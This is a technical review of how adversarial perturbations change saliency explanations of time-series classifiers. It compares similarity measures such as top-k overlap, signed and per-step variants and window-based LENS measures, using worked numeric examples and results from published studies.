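# Measuring how adversarial attacks change saliency explanations of time-series models

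## Saliency maps for time series and the attacks that change them

A saliency map, or attribution map, is a table of scores showing how much each value in a model's input contributed to its output. Researchers first made these maps for image classifiers, where the pixel scores form a heat map over the picture. They have since applied them to models that classify time series, such as heart recordings, hospital records and readings from industrial sensors. A doctor or engineer who receives an alarm can use the map to check which readings led to it.

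An attacker can greatly change the saliency map for a time series by slightly changing a few well-chosen readings, sometimes without changing the model's answer. Measuring how much the map has changed requires a measure of similarity between the original and altered maps, and most of the measures in use come from work on images, text or ranked lists. It is still unclear how well they suit time series.

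### The series and its map

A multivariate time series is a table with T rows, one for each time step, and D columns, one for each attribute (a variable recorded over time). For example, two days of hourly readings of heart rate, temperature and blood pressure make a table with T = 48 and D = 3, or 144 cells. A classifier takes in the whole table and returns a score for each possible class, such as "normal" or "abnormal". It predicts the class with the highest score.

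The explainer is the method, or the part of the model, that produces the saliency map. The map has the same T by D shape as the input. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) defines the map as a relevance score for every attribute at every time step, given a class whose score needs explaining. The same input can therefore have a different map for each class.

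Researchers also differ over what the scores in a saliency map mean. *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) defines a map by the order of its scores, so that a higher score means a more important cell. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the scores as amounts that add up to a total. Comparing two maps by rank loses nothing under the first definition but discards information under the second.

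### Where the scores come from

An obvious way to score an input value is to take the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that value changes. The trouble is that outputs flatten out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though it has raised the output from 0 to 1. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and accumulates the gradients of the output F along the way:

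IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + s(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ds

In the example, with a baseline of 0, x now gets a score of 1. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points along the line is usually within 5% of the integral. The scores can be positive or negative, and they add up to F(x) − F(x′), which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For images the baseline can be a black picture, but it is less clear what value means "no signal" in a time series, since a heart rate of zero is far from neutral.

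Attention weights offer another source of scores. They are numbers that a model computes on the way to its prediction, and they set how much each part of the input contributes to the next stage. The standard example for medical records is RETAIN, which Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, tested on the prediction of heart failure. One recurrent network (a network that processes a sequence step by step) gives each hospital visit j a weight αⱼ, and these weights are positive and sum to 1. Another gives each visit a vector βⱼ whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The score of attribute k at visit j is

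ωⱼₖ = αⱼ · W(βⱼ ⊙ eₖ) · xⱼₖ

where xⱼₖ is the recorded value, eₖ is the vector that represents attribute k inside the model, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W holds the weights of the output layer. Added together, with a constant, the scores give the number that the model converts into a probability. Since β, e and W can all be negative, so can the scores, and a negative score has a meaning of its own. When Choi and colleagues added two drugs for irregular heartbeat to one patient's record, the drugs received negative scores and the predicted risk of heart failure fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165.

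Sundararajan and colleagues warn against treating attention as attribution, because an input to a recurrent network can also affect the output through the network's memory. RETAIN's formula partly addresses this objection by including everything that multiplies the recorded value. But it holds α and β fixed, even though they also depend on the input. Both recurrent networks process the visits from latest to earliest, so a change to the last visit can alter the weights on all the others. An attacker who edits one visit may therefore change the whole map.

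Some explainers learn a mask. In TimeX, by Queen and colleagues, a separate network takes in the series and gives each cell a score between 0 and 1, the probability that the cell stays visible when the explainer masks the rest. During training, TimeX draws a yes-or-no mask from these probabilities, fills the masked cells with random values typical of the data, and passes the result to a copy of the classifier, which it tunes to behave like the original. One penalty pulls the probabilities towards a rate that the user sets, and another discourages differences between neighbouring time steps, so that the important cells tend to form connected stretches. In *TimeX++*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that the tuned copy could learn to infer the class from the masked input itself, whether or not the visible cells explain anything, so they drop the copy. Instead, another network turns the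 masked series into a complete one that resembles real data, and the original classifier has to give nearly the same output for it as for the original series. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) extends TimeX++ to counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to differ for the model to answer differently. Mask scores are never negative, so a drug that lowers the risk and a symptom that raises it can look the same on the map.

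### Perturbations and their limits

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to alter the model's output, its explanation or both. "Small" needs a defined limit, because a large change, such as replacing one patient's record with another's, would trivially change the saliency map.

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits the largest change to any single cell, known as the L∞ norm, to a tenth of the gap between the series' highest and lowest values. In a series that runs from 60 to 110, the attack can change every reading at once, each by up to 5. The same cap applies to the whole table, which makes sense only if the attributes are on similar scales.

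The alternative is to limit the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes over all cells, which allows a few large edits if the rest of the record stays the same. Razmi, Lou and colleagues chose this norm for their attack on RETAIN in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*. They argue that the L∞ norm captures trends over time poorly, and that health records are sparse, with many values that are zero or were filled in later. Their limit is also soft, meaning that the attack incurs a penalty for each unit of change, at a rate the experimenter sets. Two attacks can therefore both be small and still change the series in very different ways, so a measurement of how far the saliency maps moved is hard to interpret without knowing which limit was used.

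### When the prediction stays and when it changes

Some attacks change the saliency map but keep the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues introduced one for image classifiers, and Razmi and colleagues adapted the idea to health records. Their attack searches for a record close to the original that has the same predicted class but whose map resembles a chosen target, such as another patient's map. This is harder with RETAIN than with a method that explains the model from outside, because RETAIN uses its scores to compute the prediction, so changing them can easily change the class too.

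When an attack changes the saliency map but not the predicted class, it is mostly right to conclude that the explanation is unreliable, but the model's output can change even when the class does not. Razmi and colleagues noticed that the basic form of their attack left records near the boundary between classes, with the class unchanged but the model's confidence altered. Integrated gradients scores must then add up to a different total, so some change in the map is correct. The model may also reach the same class from new evidence, in which case an accurate map would show the change. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that errors of the model are hard to tell apart from errors of the attribution method. A large change in the map shows that the model and explainer together are unstable, but not which one is responsible.

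Other attacks change the prediction, and then the map perhaps ought to change too. If a perturbation turns "normal" into "abnormal", the explainer now explains the score of a different class, and it would be odd if the evidence for both classes looked alike. Wang and colleagues treat a change in the map as a warning signal for anyone auditing the system. Their attack, TSEF, removes this signal by forcing a wrong class while steering the map towards a reference, such as the region that supported the right class.

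The similarity between saliency maps before and after an attack can only be interpreted if we know whether the attack changed the prediction. High similarity is good for the defender if the prediction stayed the same, but if the prediction changed, it may mean that the attack went undetected.

### The steps of a comparison

Comparing two saliency maps always requires several choices, and those made before applying the formula can affect the result as much as the formula itself.

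Saliency scores can be signed or absolute. Absolute scores hide a change in sign, such as from +6 to −6. Razmi and colleagues argue for signed scores in medicine, since a clinician cares whether a drug raised or lowered the predicted risk.

The next step is normalisation, which puts both maps on a common scale. Scores are usually turned into shares by dividing by their total, but this works badly when they have mixed signs. For example, the scores 6, −5 and 1 sum to 2, which gives "shares" of 300%, −250% and 50%. Their absolute values sum to 12 and give shares of 50%, 42% and 8%. Normalising also hides any change in the overall size of the scores, which is tied to the model's output when the saliency method satisfies completeness.

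The measure turns the two maps into one number. It can compare them over the whole table, one attribute at a time, or one time step at a time. Earlier attacks on images mostly used top-k overlap, the share of the k highest-scored cells that two maps have in common. Rank correlations and distances between distributions are other options.

The experimenter then averages the similarity over many samples. An average of 0.5 can mean that every map changed by half, or that half the maps did not change and the other half changed completely.

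Last, a threshold may turn the number into success or failure. An ordinary attack on a classifier succeeds when the predicted class changes. Razmi and colleagues point out that a saliency map has no equally clear dividing line, so any success rate for an attack on explanations depends on a threshold that someone chose.

### What is different about time

*On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Balestra, Li and Müller, 2023) notes that swapping rows or columns of pixels can alter what an image shows, whereas in a time series only swaps along the time axis do so. The order of the attributes is arbitrary, so heart rate may be in column 1 or column 7, and distance is meaningful only along the time axis. A high saliency score that moves from heart rate at three o'clock to heart rate at four o'clock has moved a little. A move from heart rate to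 potassium, which is measured in a different unit, is not small just because the two columns are adjacent.

There is some reason to tolerate small time shifts in a saliency map. Single steps in a series often carry little information, as Queen and colleagues observe, and patterns show up over longer segments. Confusion between attributes is harder to excuse, though explainers are prone to it even without an attack. In tests on synthetic data, Ismail and colleagues found that saliency methods often identified the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every attribute at those steps.

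Recent time steps may also deserve more weight, depending on the task. According to Razmi and colleagues, clinicians care more about readings close to the onset of disease. Choi and colleagues designed RETAIN so that recent visits would tend to receive more attention. In a heart recording, however, the informative wave can come anywhere.

In this example, the series has one attribute and eight time steps. Map A is the original saliency map, with scores in percent, and maps B and C are altered versions of it.

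| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 5 | 40 | 9 | 30 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Map B | 2 | 5 | 40 | 9 | 30 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Map C | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 40 | 9 | 30 |

B is A shifted one step later, and C is A shifted four steps later. Scores shifted past the end wrap around to the beginning. A real delay would not do this, but wrapping keeps the same eight scores in every map, so only their positions differ.

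Most readers would call B close to A and C far from it. The two peaks are at steps 2 and 4 in A, at steps 3 and 5 in B, and in the second half of the series in C. Even a one-step shift might matter to a doctor if each step were a month. The simplest comparison, which adds up the absolute differences cell by cell, hardly separates B from C. It gives 118 points between A and B and 144 between A and C, out of a possible 200. The sum ignores distance, so a peak that has moved by one step counts as missing from its old place, just as it would if it had moved by four.

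## Top-k overlap and why it misleads on sequences

The cell-by-cell sum gives every cell of a map the same attention, although a doctor would probably look only at the two peaks. Top-k overlap keeps the peaks and drops the rest. It takes the k highest-scored cells of the original map, Sₖ, and the k highest-scored cells of the altered map, Tₖ, counts the cells they share, and divides by k:

overlap = |Sₖ ∩ Tₖ| / k

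The result is 1 when both maps select the same k cells, in any order, and 0 when they select entirely different ones. Many papers call this measure top-k intersection, but *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls it precision@k.

### Its origin in image classification

Top-k overlap comes from *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017; published at AAAI in 2019), the first work to attack saliency maps. They used both top-k overlap and a rank correlation over all pixels to measure how much their attacks changed a map. They included top-k overlap because in many settings only the most important features matter.

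Their main experiment used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and three explainers: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through the network. They set k to 1,000 pixels. One attack lowered the scores of the original top 1,000 pixels, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible. As a baseline, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by the same amount. At a change of 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, this random noise brought the average overlap below 30% for all three explainers, and the two attacks brought it lower still.

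In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues remark that the noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, although an overlap below 30% would suggest a ruined explanation. The two attacks also reduced overlap about equally, even though the centre-of-mass attack changed the maps more visibly. Of the measures they tried, how far the centre of mass moved agreed best with the change they perceived. Their judgement was subjective, but it is evidence against top-k overlap from the same work that introduced it.

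### Shifts in time

With k = 2, the top cells are steps 2 and 4 in map A, steps 3 and 5 in map B, and steps 6 and 8 in map C. A shares no top cells with B or C, so both score 0. B was slightly closer to A than C was under the cell-by-cell sum, but top-k overlap loses even that small difference.

The same thing happens with images. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023) repeated the top-k attack on two sets of small grey images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes. Overlap was near 40%, but rose above 90% when they also let a pixel match its immediate neighbours, though a looser match also succeeds more often by chance. Most of the top pixels had moved very little. They also found that random noise can look as damaging as a purpose-built attack under the usual measures, and describe a "false sense of fragility".

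A shift of a given size reduces top-k overlap more when the peak is narrow. Suppose that the important cells form a solid block of w steps, that k equals w, and that the block moves by s steps. The overlap is then (w − s)/w for s ≤ w. A one-step shift reduces the overlap from 1 to 0.9 for a ten-step block, but to 0 for a one-step spike. An explainer such as TimeX, whose training pushes important cells into connected stretches, would therefore look more robust than one with spiky maps, even if an attack had shifted both by one step.

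### Sign, size and attributes

A change of sign can affect the overlap only if the experimenter ranks the cells by signed score. Suppose four cells have scores 6, −5, 1 and 0.5, an attack turns the −5 into +5, and k = 2. If the ranking uses absolute scores, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, the top cells are the first and second both before and after the attack, so the overlap is 1. If the ranking uses signed scores, the top cells are the first and third before the attack and the first and second after it, so the overlap is 0.5. Signed ranking therefore reveals the attack, but its original top set excludes the −5, which was the strongest evidence against the prediction. Razmi and colleagues keep the absolute ranking and also check that the signs agree.

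Top-k overlap does not use the size of the scores once the cells are ranked. Consider a map with the scores 12, 15, 12, 14, 12, 12, 12 and 11. Its two highest cells are steps 2 and 4, the same as in map A, so with k = 2 the overlap is 1. Yet those two cells hold 70% of the total in map A and only 29% here, so this map, unlike map A, gives a reader almost no indication of where to look.

In a multivariate series, a single ranking pools attributes that may not be comparable, a problem that images mostly lack. Suppose heart rate has saliency scores of 20, 18, 15 and 12 over four hours, and potassium has 9, 1, 1 and 1. With k = 4, the top set is the four heart-rate cells. If an attack moves potassium's 9 from the first hour to the last, the overlap stays at 1, but a doctor who follows potassium would now look at the wrong reading. For plain gradients, even the choice of unit can matter. A gradient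 per kilopascal is about 7.5 times a gradient per millimetre of mercury, so unless the data are rescaled first, switching blood pressure from millimetres of mercury to kilopascals could fill the top set with blood-pressure cells without changing the model's behaviour.

### The choice of k

The same two maps can get almost any score, depending on k. For the worked example the overlaps are:

| k | A and B | A and C | Chance level |
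|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a small k, the score changes in large steps. With k = 2 it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so swapping one cell changes it by 0.5. Going from k = 2 to k = 3 raises the similarity of A and B from 0 to 0.67. The measure now separates B from C, but only by luck, because the two shared cells are steps 3 and 4, and each is a peak in one map and the dip between the peaks in the other.

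A large k includes cells that hardly matter. From k = 5 onwards, the top sets contain scores of 5% or less, and C begins to overlap with A. This is partly arithmetic, because once k exceeds half of n, the number of cells, two sets of k cells must share at least 2k − n of them. C shares exactly this minimum with A at every k above 4, and none at k = 4 or below. C scores 0.86 at k = 7 even though no map could overlap less with A.

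Sparse records make this worse. RETAIN multiplies each score by the recorded value, so a value of zero always gets a score of zero. Suppose two maps of a 144-cell table each have ten non-zero scores, all in different cells, and k = 20. Each map's top 20 then includes ten cells tied at zero. If the sorting routine breaks ties by position, both maps take nearly the same ten cells from the start of the table, and their overlap is about 0.5 even though they share no non-zero cells.

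The choice of k seems to affect the ranking of conditions less than it affects the overlap values themselves. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied how much saliency maps differ between equally accurate networks, without any attacker. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed in starting weights, training data order, or dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), then compared the maps of networks that gave the same answer, with k at 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of the features. The overlap values changed with k, but the order of the conditions stayed broadly the same. New starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap, and only conditions with similar values changed places. Their data were tables and images, so for time series it would be sensible to check the order at several values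 of k before relying on it.

### The chance level

Two unrelated maps can share some top cells by chance. If Tₖ were a random choice of k cells out of n, each cell of Sₖ would be in it with probability k/n, so the average overlap would be k/n. For two cells out of eight, that is 0.25. Papers rarely report this figure, although readers need it to judge whether an overlap of 0.5 is high or low.

Accidental agreement is about as high on average for tables as for images, because k is a fixed share of n. Apicella and colleagues suggest that it is more likely on their colour images, where the top 10% covers about 307 values, than on tables, where it covers a handful, but the difference is in the spread. Two random sets of 307 values out of 3,072 nearly always share about 20 to 40 of them, or 7% to 13%. Two random pairs from 21 features share nothing 81% of the time and share half or all of their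 features the rest of the time. A single comparison is therefore much less informative on a small table.

When k is fixed, the chance level varies between data sets, so comparing their overlaps can mislead. Chen and colleagues attacked undefended classifiers and reported the overlap on several kinds of data, along with k and the number of features, which together determine the chance level. The last column of the table corrects for chance by subtracting the chance level from the overlap and dividing by one minus the chance level, so 0% means no better than chance and 100% means identical top-k sets.

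| Data | k of n | Chance level | Overlap after attack | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (table) | 8 of 28 | 29% | 88% | 83% |
| Bank (table) | 8 of 18 | 44% | 83% | 69% |
| COMPAS (table) | 8 of 16 | 50% | 84% | 68% |
| MNIST (digits) | 50 of 784 | 6% | 59% | 56% |
| BP (brain networks) | 50 of 3,240 | 2% | 69% | 69% |

Explanations on COMPAS look much more robust than those on BP before the correction (84% against 69%), but equally robust after it. Ghorbani and colleagues may have seen the same effect when they found small CIFAR-10 images harder to attack than ImageNet photographs. They attribute the difference to the smaller number of inputs. But they used k = 100 on images of 1,024 pixels, which gives a chance overlap of 10%. For a photograph of the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, k = 1,000 gives only 2%.

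For many time series, k/n is too low a baseline because maps from the same model tend to have high scores in the same places. Take 48 hours of three attributes, or 144 cells, with k = 9. The overlap expected by chance is 6%. But if the model gives high scores only to the last 12 hours, the top cells come from 36 candidates, and two otherwise unrelated maps share 25% of their top cells on average. A better baseline would be the average overlap between maps of different patients' unattacked records.

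### Close scores and ranking explanation thickness

A top-k set changes when a cell just inside it swaps ranks with a cell just outside it, which happens more easily when their scores are close. In map A, the second-highest score is 30 and the third is 9, so only a large change would alter the top 2. The fourth-highest score is 7, so moving slightly more than one point from step 3 to step 5 swaps the third and fourth cells. The top-3 overlap then falls to 0.67, while the top-2 overlap stays at 1.

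Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, turned this observation into a measure called ranking explanation thickness. It starts from the gap between the scores I of two cells i and j for an input x:

h(x, i, j) = Iᵢ(x) − Iⱼ(x)

The next step is to draw a slightly perturbed input x′ at random, move in a straight line from x to x′, and average the gap along the way. The thickness of the pair is the expected value of this average over many draws:

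Θ(i, j) = E [ ∫₀¹ h(x + t(x′ − x), i, j) dt ]

The top-k thickness is the mean of Θ over all k(n − k) pairs with one cell inside the top set and one outside. Another version records only the share of the path on which cell i stays ahead of cell j, which is easier to read as a probability. Chen and colleagues prefer the gap because a yes-or-no count provides no gradient for training. Their training method, R2ET, uses thickness to make a model's top features harder to displace. It widens the gaps and limits how fast the scores can change, since a pair can swap only if the perturbation is large enough to close its gap.

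In the 2024 experiments, thickness was a good predictor of how hard a record was to attack. On COMPAS, the correlation between a record's thickness and the number of steps an attacker needed for the first swap was 0.89. The correlation was only 0.06 for the Hessian norm, a measure of curvature that earlier defences had tried to reduce. R2ET raised the overlap after an attack from 59% to 86% on MNIST and from 46% to 72% on ADHD, another set of brain networks. On COMPAS, however, replacing the network's activation function with a smoother one gave 99.5% overlap, compared with 92% for R2ET. The eight data sets were tables, images and graphs, but not time series.

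Thickness and the number of steps to the first swap both describe how stable the ranking is, so their correlation of 0.89 is not very surprising. It doesn't show whether a swap would matter to a reader. Thickness also averages over pairs, whereas an attacker needs to swap only the weakest pair. For map A before any perturbation, the average gap between the cells inside and outside the top set falls modestly, from 30 points at k = 2 to 22 at k = 3, while the narrowest gap falls from 21 points to 2. Chen and colleagues consider a variant restricted to the pairs with the smallest gaps, which would better indicate vulnerability to an attack on a single pair.

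### Reasons to keep the measure

Top-k overlap does match how people use saliency maps. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* explains a model of patients' diagnoses and prescriptions by counting how often each code falls among the top 10% of attributed features in a patient's sequence. An attack that changed the scores of the other 90% but left the same features in the top 10% would not alter that count.

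Distances between whole maps can also mislead in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two altered versions of one map from a table of personal data. The version closer to the original in Euclidean distance shared only two of the original's top three features, while the more distant one shared all three. The same mismatch appears in attacks on the ADHD data, where one that maximised the squared difference between maps left 81% of the top features in place and one aimed at the ranking left 46%. A defender who tested only the first attack would greatly overestimate how stable the top features are.

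Because top-k overlap is a simple count, it also lends itself to proofs. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023) describes a method that certifies how many of the top k pixels an altered image must still share with the original. In principle, top-k overlap also lets researchers compare new results with old ones. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) reported top-100 and top-1,000 overlap, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) still lists top-k intersection among the ranking measures in use. But results are comparable only if k is the same. On MNIST, Kamath and colleagues used k = 100 and Chen and colleagues used k = 50, so the overlap expected by chance is 13% and 6% respectively.

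Razmi and colleagues call plain top-k overlap unsuitable for health records, but two of their three proposed replacements are modified forms of it.

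## Overlap measures that respect sign, time and neighbourhood

Razmi and colleagues still compare the highest-scored cells of two maps, but they change which matches count and how they rank the cells. Researchers working on images instead let a cell match its neighbours.

### Matches that keep their sign

Signed top-K ranks the cells by absolute score and counts a shared cell only if its score has the same sign in both maps. Let S be the K cells with the highest absolute scores in the original map Φ, and T the same for the altered map Φ′. Then

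signed top-K = |{c ∈ S ∩ T : Φ(c) × Φ′(c) > 0}|

Dividing the resulting count by K gives a share that can be compared directly with plain overlap. In the earlier example, an attack turned a score of −5 into +5, but plain overlap on absolute scores stayed at 1. Only one of the top two cells kept its sign, so the share is 0.5.

The formula also stops zeros from counting as matches, because a cell that scores zero in either map gives a product of zero. This removes the false matches that ties produce in sparse records. Two maps that each have ten non-zero scores, all in different cells, now get 0 at K = 20, where plain overlap gave about 0.5. But a map with ten non-zero scores gets only 0.5 when compared with itself at the same K, so K should not exceed the number of non-zero scores.

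*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) had already proposed nearly the same measure, called sign agreement, for any two explanations. In the version that *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses, a sign can be positive, negative or zero, so two zeros agree. A sparse map then matches itself fully, but the false matches return. Both works also use a stricter measure, signed rank agreement, which requires a shared cell to keep both its sign and its rank, because practitioners also regarded a different order as a disagreement. This measure is probably too strict for attacks. If one new cell enters at the top and pushes the others down a place, signed rank agreement falls to 0, even though K − 1 of the original K cells remain in the top K.

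The effect of the sign condition depends on the explainer. TimeX's mask scores are never negative, so its signed top-K overlap is the same as plain overlap, apart from the zeros. If positive and negative scores are equally common and the signs in the two maps are unrelated, the condition halves the chance level from K/n to K/(2n). It also treats all sign changes alike, so a cell that goes from 0.01 to −0.01 lowers the overlap as much as one that goes from 6 to −6. A small K keeps cells with near-zero scores out of the comparison. Razmi and colleagues recommend a small K for their records, where most scores far from the latest hours were close to zero.

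### Separate rankings at each time step

Razmi and colleagues' other overlap measure, asymmetrical signed top-K, ranks the attributes at each time step separately. It counts the signed matches at every step t and adds them up with a weight φₜ:

asymmetrical signed top-K = Σₜ φₜ × (signed top-K at step t)

The scores of different attributes are arguably comparable at the moment of measurement. In the following example, an attack changes the scores at step 2 but not at step 1.

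| | Heart rate | Blood pressure | Potassium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, before and after | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Step 2, before | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Step 2, after | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

With K = 1, step 1 counts as a match because blood pressure is the top attribute in both maps and stays negative. Step 2 does not match because the top attribute changes from heart rate to blood pressure. If the steps have weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. Signed top-2 over the whole table gives a higher score, 1/2. Its top cells are heart rate and blood pressure at step 2 before the attack, and blood pressure and potassium at step 2 after it. Only blood pressure is in both sets, and it keeps its sign.

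The per-step score is just as sensitive to K. Divided by K, it rises from 0.2 to 0.6 at K = 2 and 0.73 at K = 3. An unsigned version would reach 1 at K = 3, because every attribute is then in the top set. The signed version stays below 1 because potassium's saliency has changed sign.

The weights affect the score even more. With equal weights, the score at K = 1 would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. Razmi and colleagues suggest basing the weights on medical knowledge, for example by giving more weight to the hours before the onset of a disease. The weights can also be derived from the model by summing the saliency scores of all attributes at each time step and averaging these sums over 100 random unattacked records. Because the weights come from these records, an attacker can't change them by changing the record under test.

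A plain sum of signed scores is risky, however, because positive and negative scores cancel. If the record in the table were typical, step 1 would get a weight of 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0 and drop out of the measure. A step with mostly negative scores would get a negative weight, and matches there would lower the similarity. Summing absolute scores avoids both problems. The sums here are 0.6 and 1.7, which normalise to weights of 0.26 and 0.74.

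More seriously, ranking within each step hides any movement of saliency between steps. Maps A, B and C have only one attribute, which always ranks first, so B and C both score a perfect 1 against A. With several attributes, an attack could divide all the scores at the decisive hour by 100 and the measure would still be 1, because their order and signs would not change.

The measure also does not fully solve the problem of attributes on different scales. In the earlier example with heart rate and potassium, an attack moved potassium's only high score from the first hour to the last. Heart rate has the higher score at every hour before and after the attack, so with K = 1 the measure again gives 1. Ranking the hours within each attribute would reveal the move, because potassium's top hour changes.

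### Matches within a window

Kamath and colleagues deal with movement directly. Their locality-sensitive measures, LENS for short, accept a match if the other map has a top cell nearby. Let N_w(S) be the set of all cells within w positions of some cell in S. In an image, this puts a square of 2w + 1 by 2w + 1 pixels around each top pixel. With S and T as the top k cells of the original and altered maps, the measure has two forms:

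LENS precision = |S ∩ N_w(T)| / k

LENS recall = |T ∩ N_w(S)| / k

Precision is the share of original top cells with an altered top cell nearby, and recall is the share of altered top cells with an original one nearby. Information retrieval would usually swap these names if the original map were the reference. At w = 0, both equal plain overlap.

The two forms can differ because several cells may match the same neighbour. Suppose w = 1 and the top cells are steps 2 and 10 in the original map and steps 2 and 3 in the altered one. Both altered cells are within one step of step 2, so recall is 1. But no altered cell is within one step of step 10, so precision is 0.5.

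On small images, a window of one pixel raised the similarity after an attack from near 40% to above 90%, but those figures are for precision alone. On the handwritten digits, Kamath and colleagues found a precision of 94% but a recall of only 62%, so more than a third of the altered map's top pixels had no original top pixel next to them. The attack had moved some importance to new places as well as shifting some of it slightly. On the pictures of clothes, recall was 91%, so the attack does seem to have moved most top pixels only slightly.

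Kamath and colleagues add the unmatched shares into a distance, d_w = (1 − precision) + (1 − recall), and prove that it shrinks or stays the same as the window widens. For w₁ ≤ w₂,

d_w₂ ≤ d_w₁ ≤ |S △ T| / k

where S △ T is the set of cells that belong to only one of the two top sets. The proof is short: a wider window contains the narrower one, so it can add matches but never remove any. A rise in similarity after adding a window is therefore no evidence in itself that an attack was weak.

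This distance also violates the triangle inequality. Take three maps whose single highest cell is at step 1, step 2 and step 3, with k = 1 and w = 1. The distance from the first map to the second is 0, and so is the distance from the second to the third, but the distance from the first to the third is 2, the maximum. A peak can therefore move anywhere through a series of small shifts, each with a distance of 0. Kamath and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of these distances over all k and w stays below a true metric, but this bound does not make the distance for a fixed window a metric.

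They apply the same idea to rank correlation, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely two maps agree on the order of the cells. They replace each score with the average over its window, then compute the correlation on the smoothed maps. With w = 1 and zeros beyond the ends of the series, smoothing raises Spearman's rank correlation between A and B from 0.52 to 0.74, while the correlation between A and C stays strongly negative, changing from −0.86 to −0.79. Smoothing never increases the Euclidean distance between two maps, so earlier proofs that limit how far gradients can move in that distance still hold. In signed maps, though, smoothing can erase information, because scores of +6 and −6 in neighbouring hours cancel.

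### Spread-out cells and the ImageNet results

Kamath and colleagues also propose a different way to choose the top cells. They argue that maps are easier to attack when the top pixels are concentrated in one part of the image. Their variant selects the highest-scored pixel, excludes all others in its window, and repeats this with the remaining pixels until it has k pixels.

They state that this set has the highest total score of any k pixels that are far enough apart, but that is not always true. For a series with scores 9, 10, 9, 1 and 1, with k = 2 and w = 1, the procedure takes the 10, rules out both 9s, and then takes a 1, for a total of 11. The two 9s are far enough apart and total 18. This could matter for time series, where a broad peak with two strong shoulders is common.

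Kamath and colleagues tested the measures by adding random noise to ImageNet photographs. The table shows how similar the maps were before and after the noise for a normally trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with k = 1,000. The columns with a window use recall.

| Explainer | Top-k overlap | Window, w = 3 | Window, w = 3, spread-out cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
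| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The chance level rises steeply along with the scores for integrated gradients, whose maps appear to turn from fragile to robust. The images have 227 by 227 pixels, so 1,000 random pixels cover 1.9% of the image on their own and about 61% with 7 by 7 windows. Real top pixels cluster, so their windows overlap more and cover less, and the chance level for the middle column is probably lower. Windows around spread-out pixels overlap less and, by a rough estimate, cover a little over 70% of the image.

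The last row of the table fits this explanation. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, has few matches even with a window, but scores 0.75 when the cells are also spread out. Spreading the cells without a window does not help. Integrated gradients then score 0.24, slightly less than the plain 0.26. Most of the apparent robustness in the last column may therefore come from how much of the input the windows cover.

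The window alone has better evidence in its favour. On SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier, Kamath and colleagues compared the same noise with the attack that lowers the top pixels' scores, using integrated gradients:

| Change to the image | Top-k overlap | Window, w = 3 | Window, w = 3, spread-out cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Top-k attack | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
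| Difference | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

Measuring overlap within a window restores most of the similarity between maps after noise but not after the attack, so it distinguishes the two better than plain overlap does. When the cells are spread out, however, the attack looks almost harmless.

The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion about defences. When noise was added to the inputs, adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, lowered the plain overlap of integrated gradients on ResNet50 from 0.26 to 0.19. But with a window of 3, the similarity rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.73.

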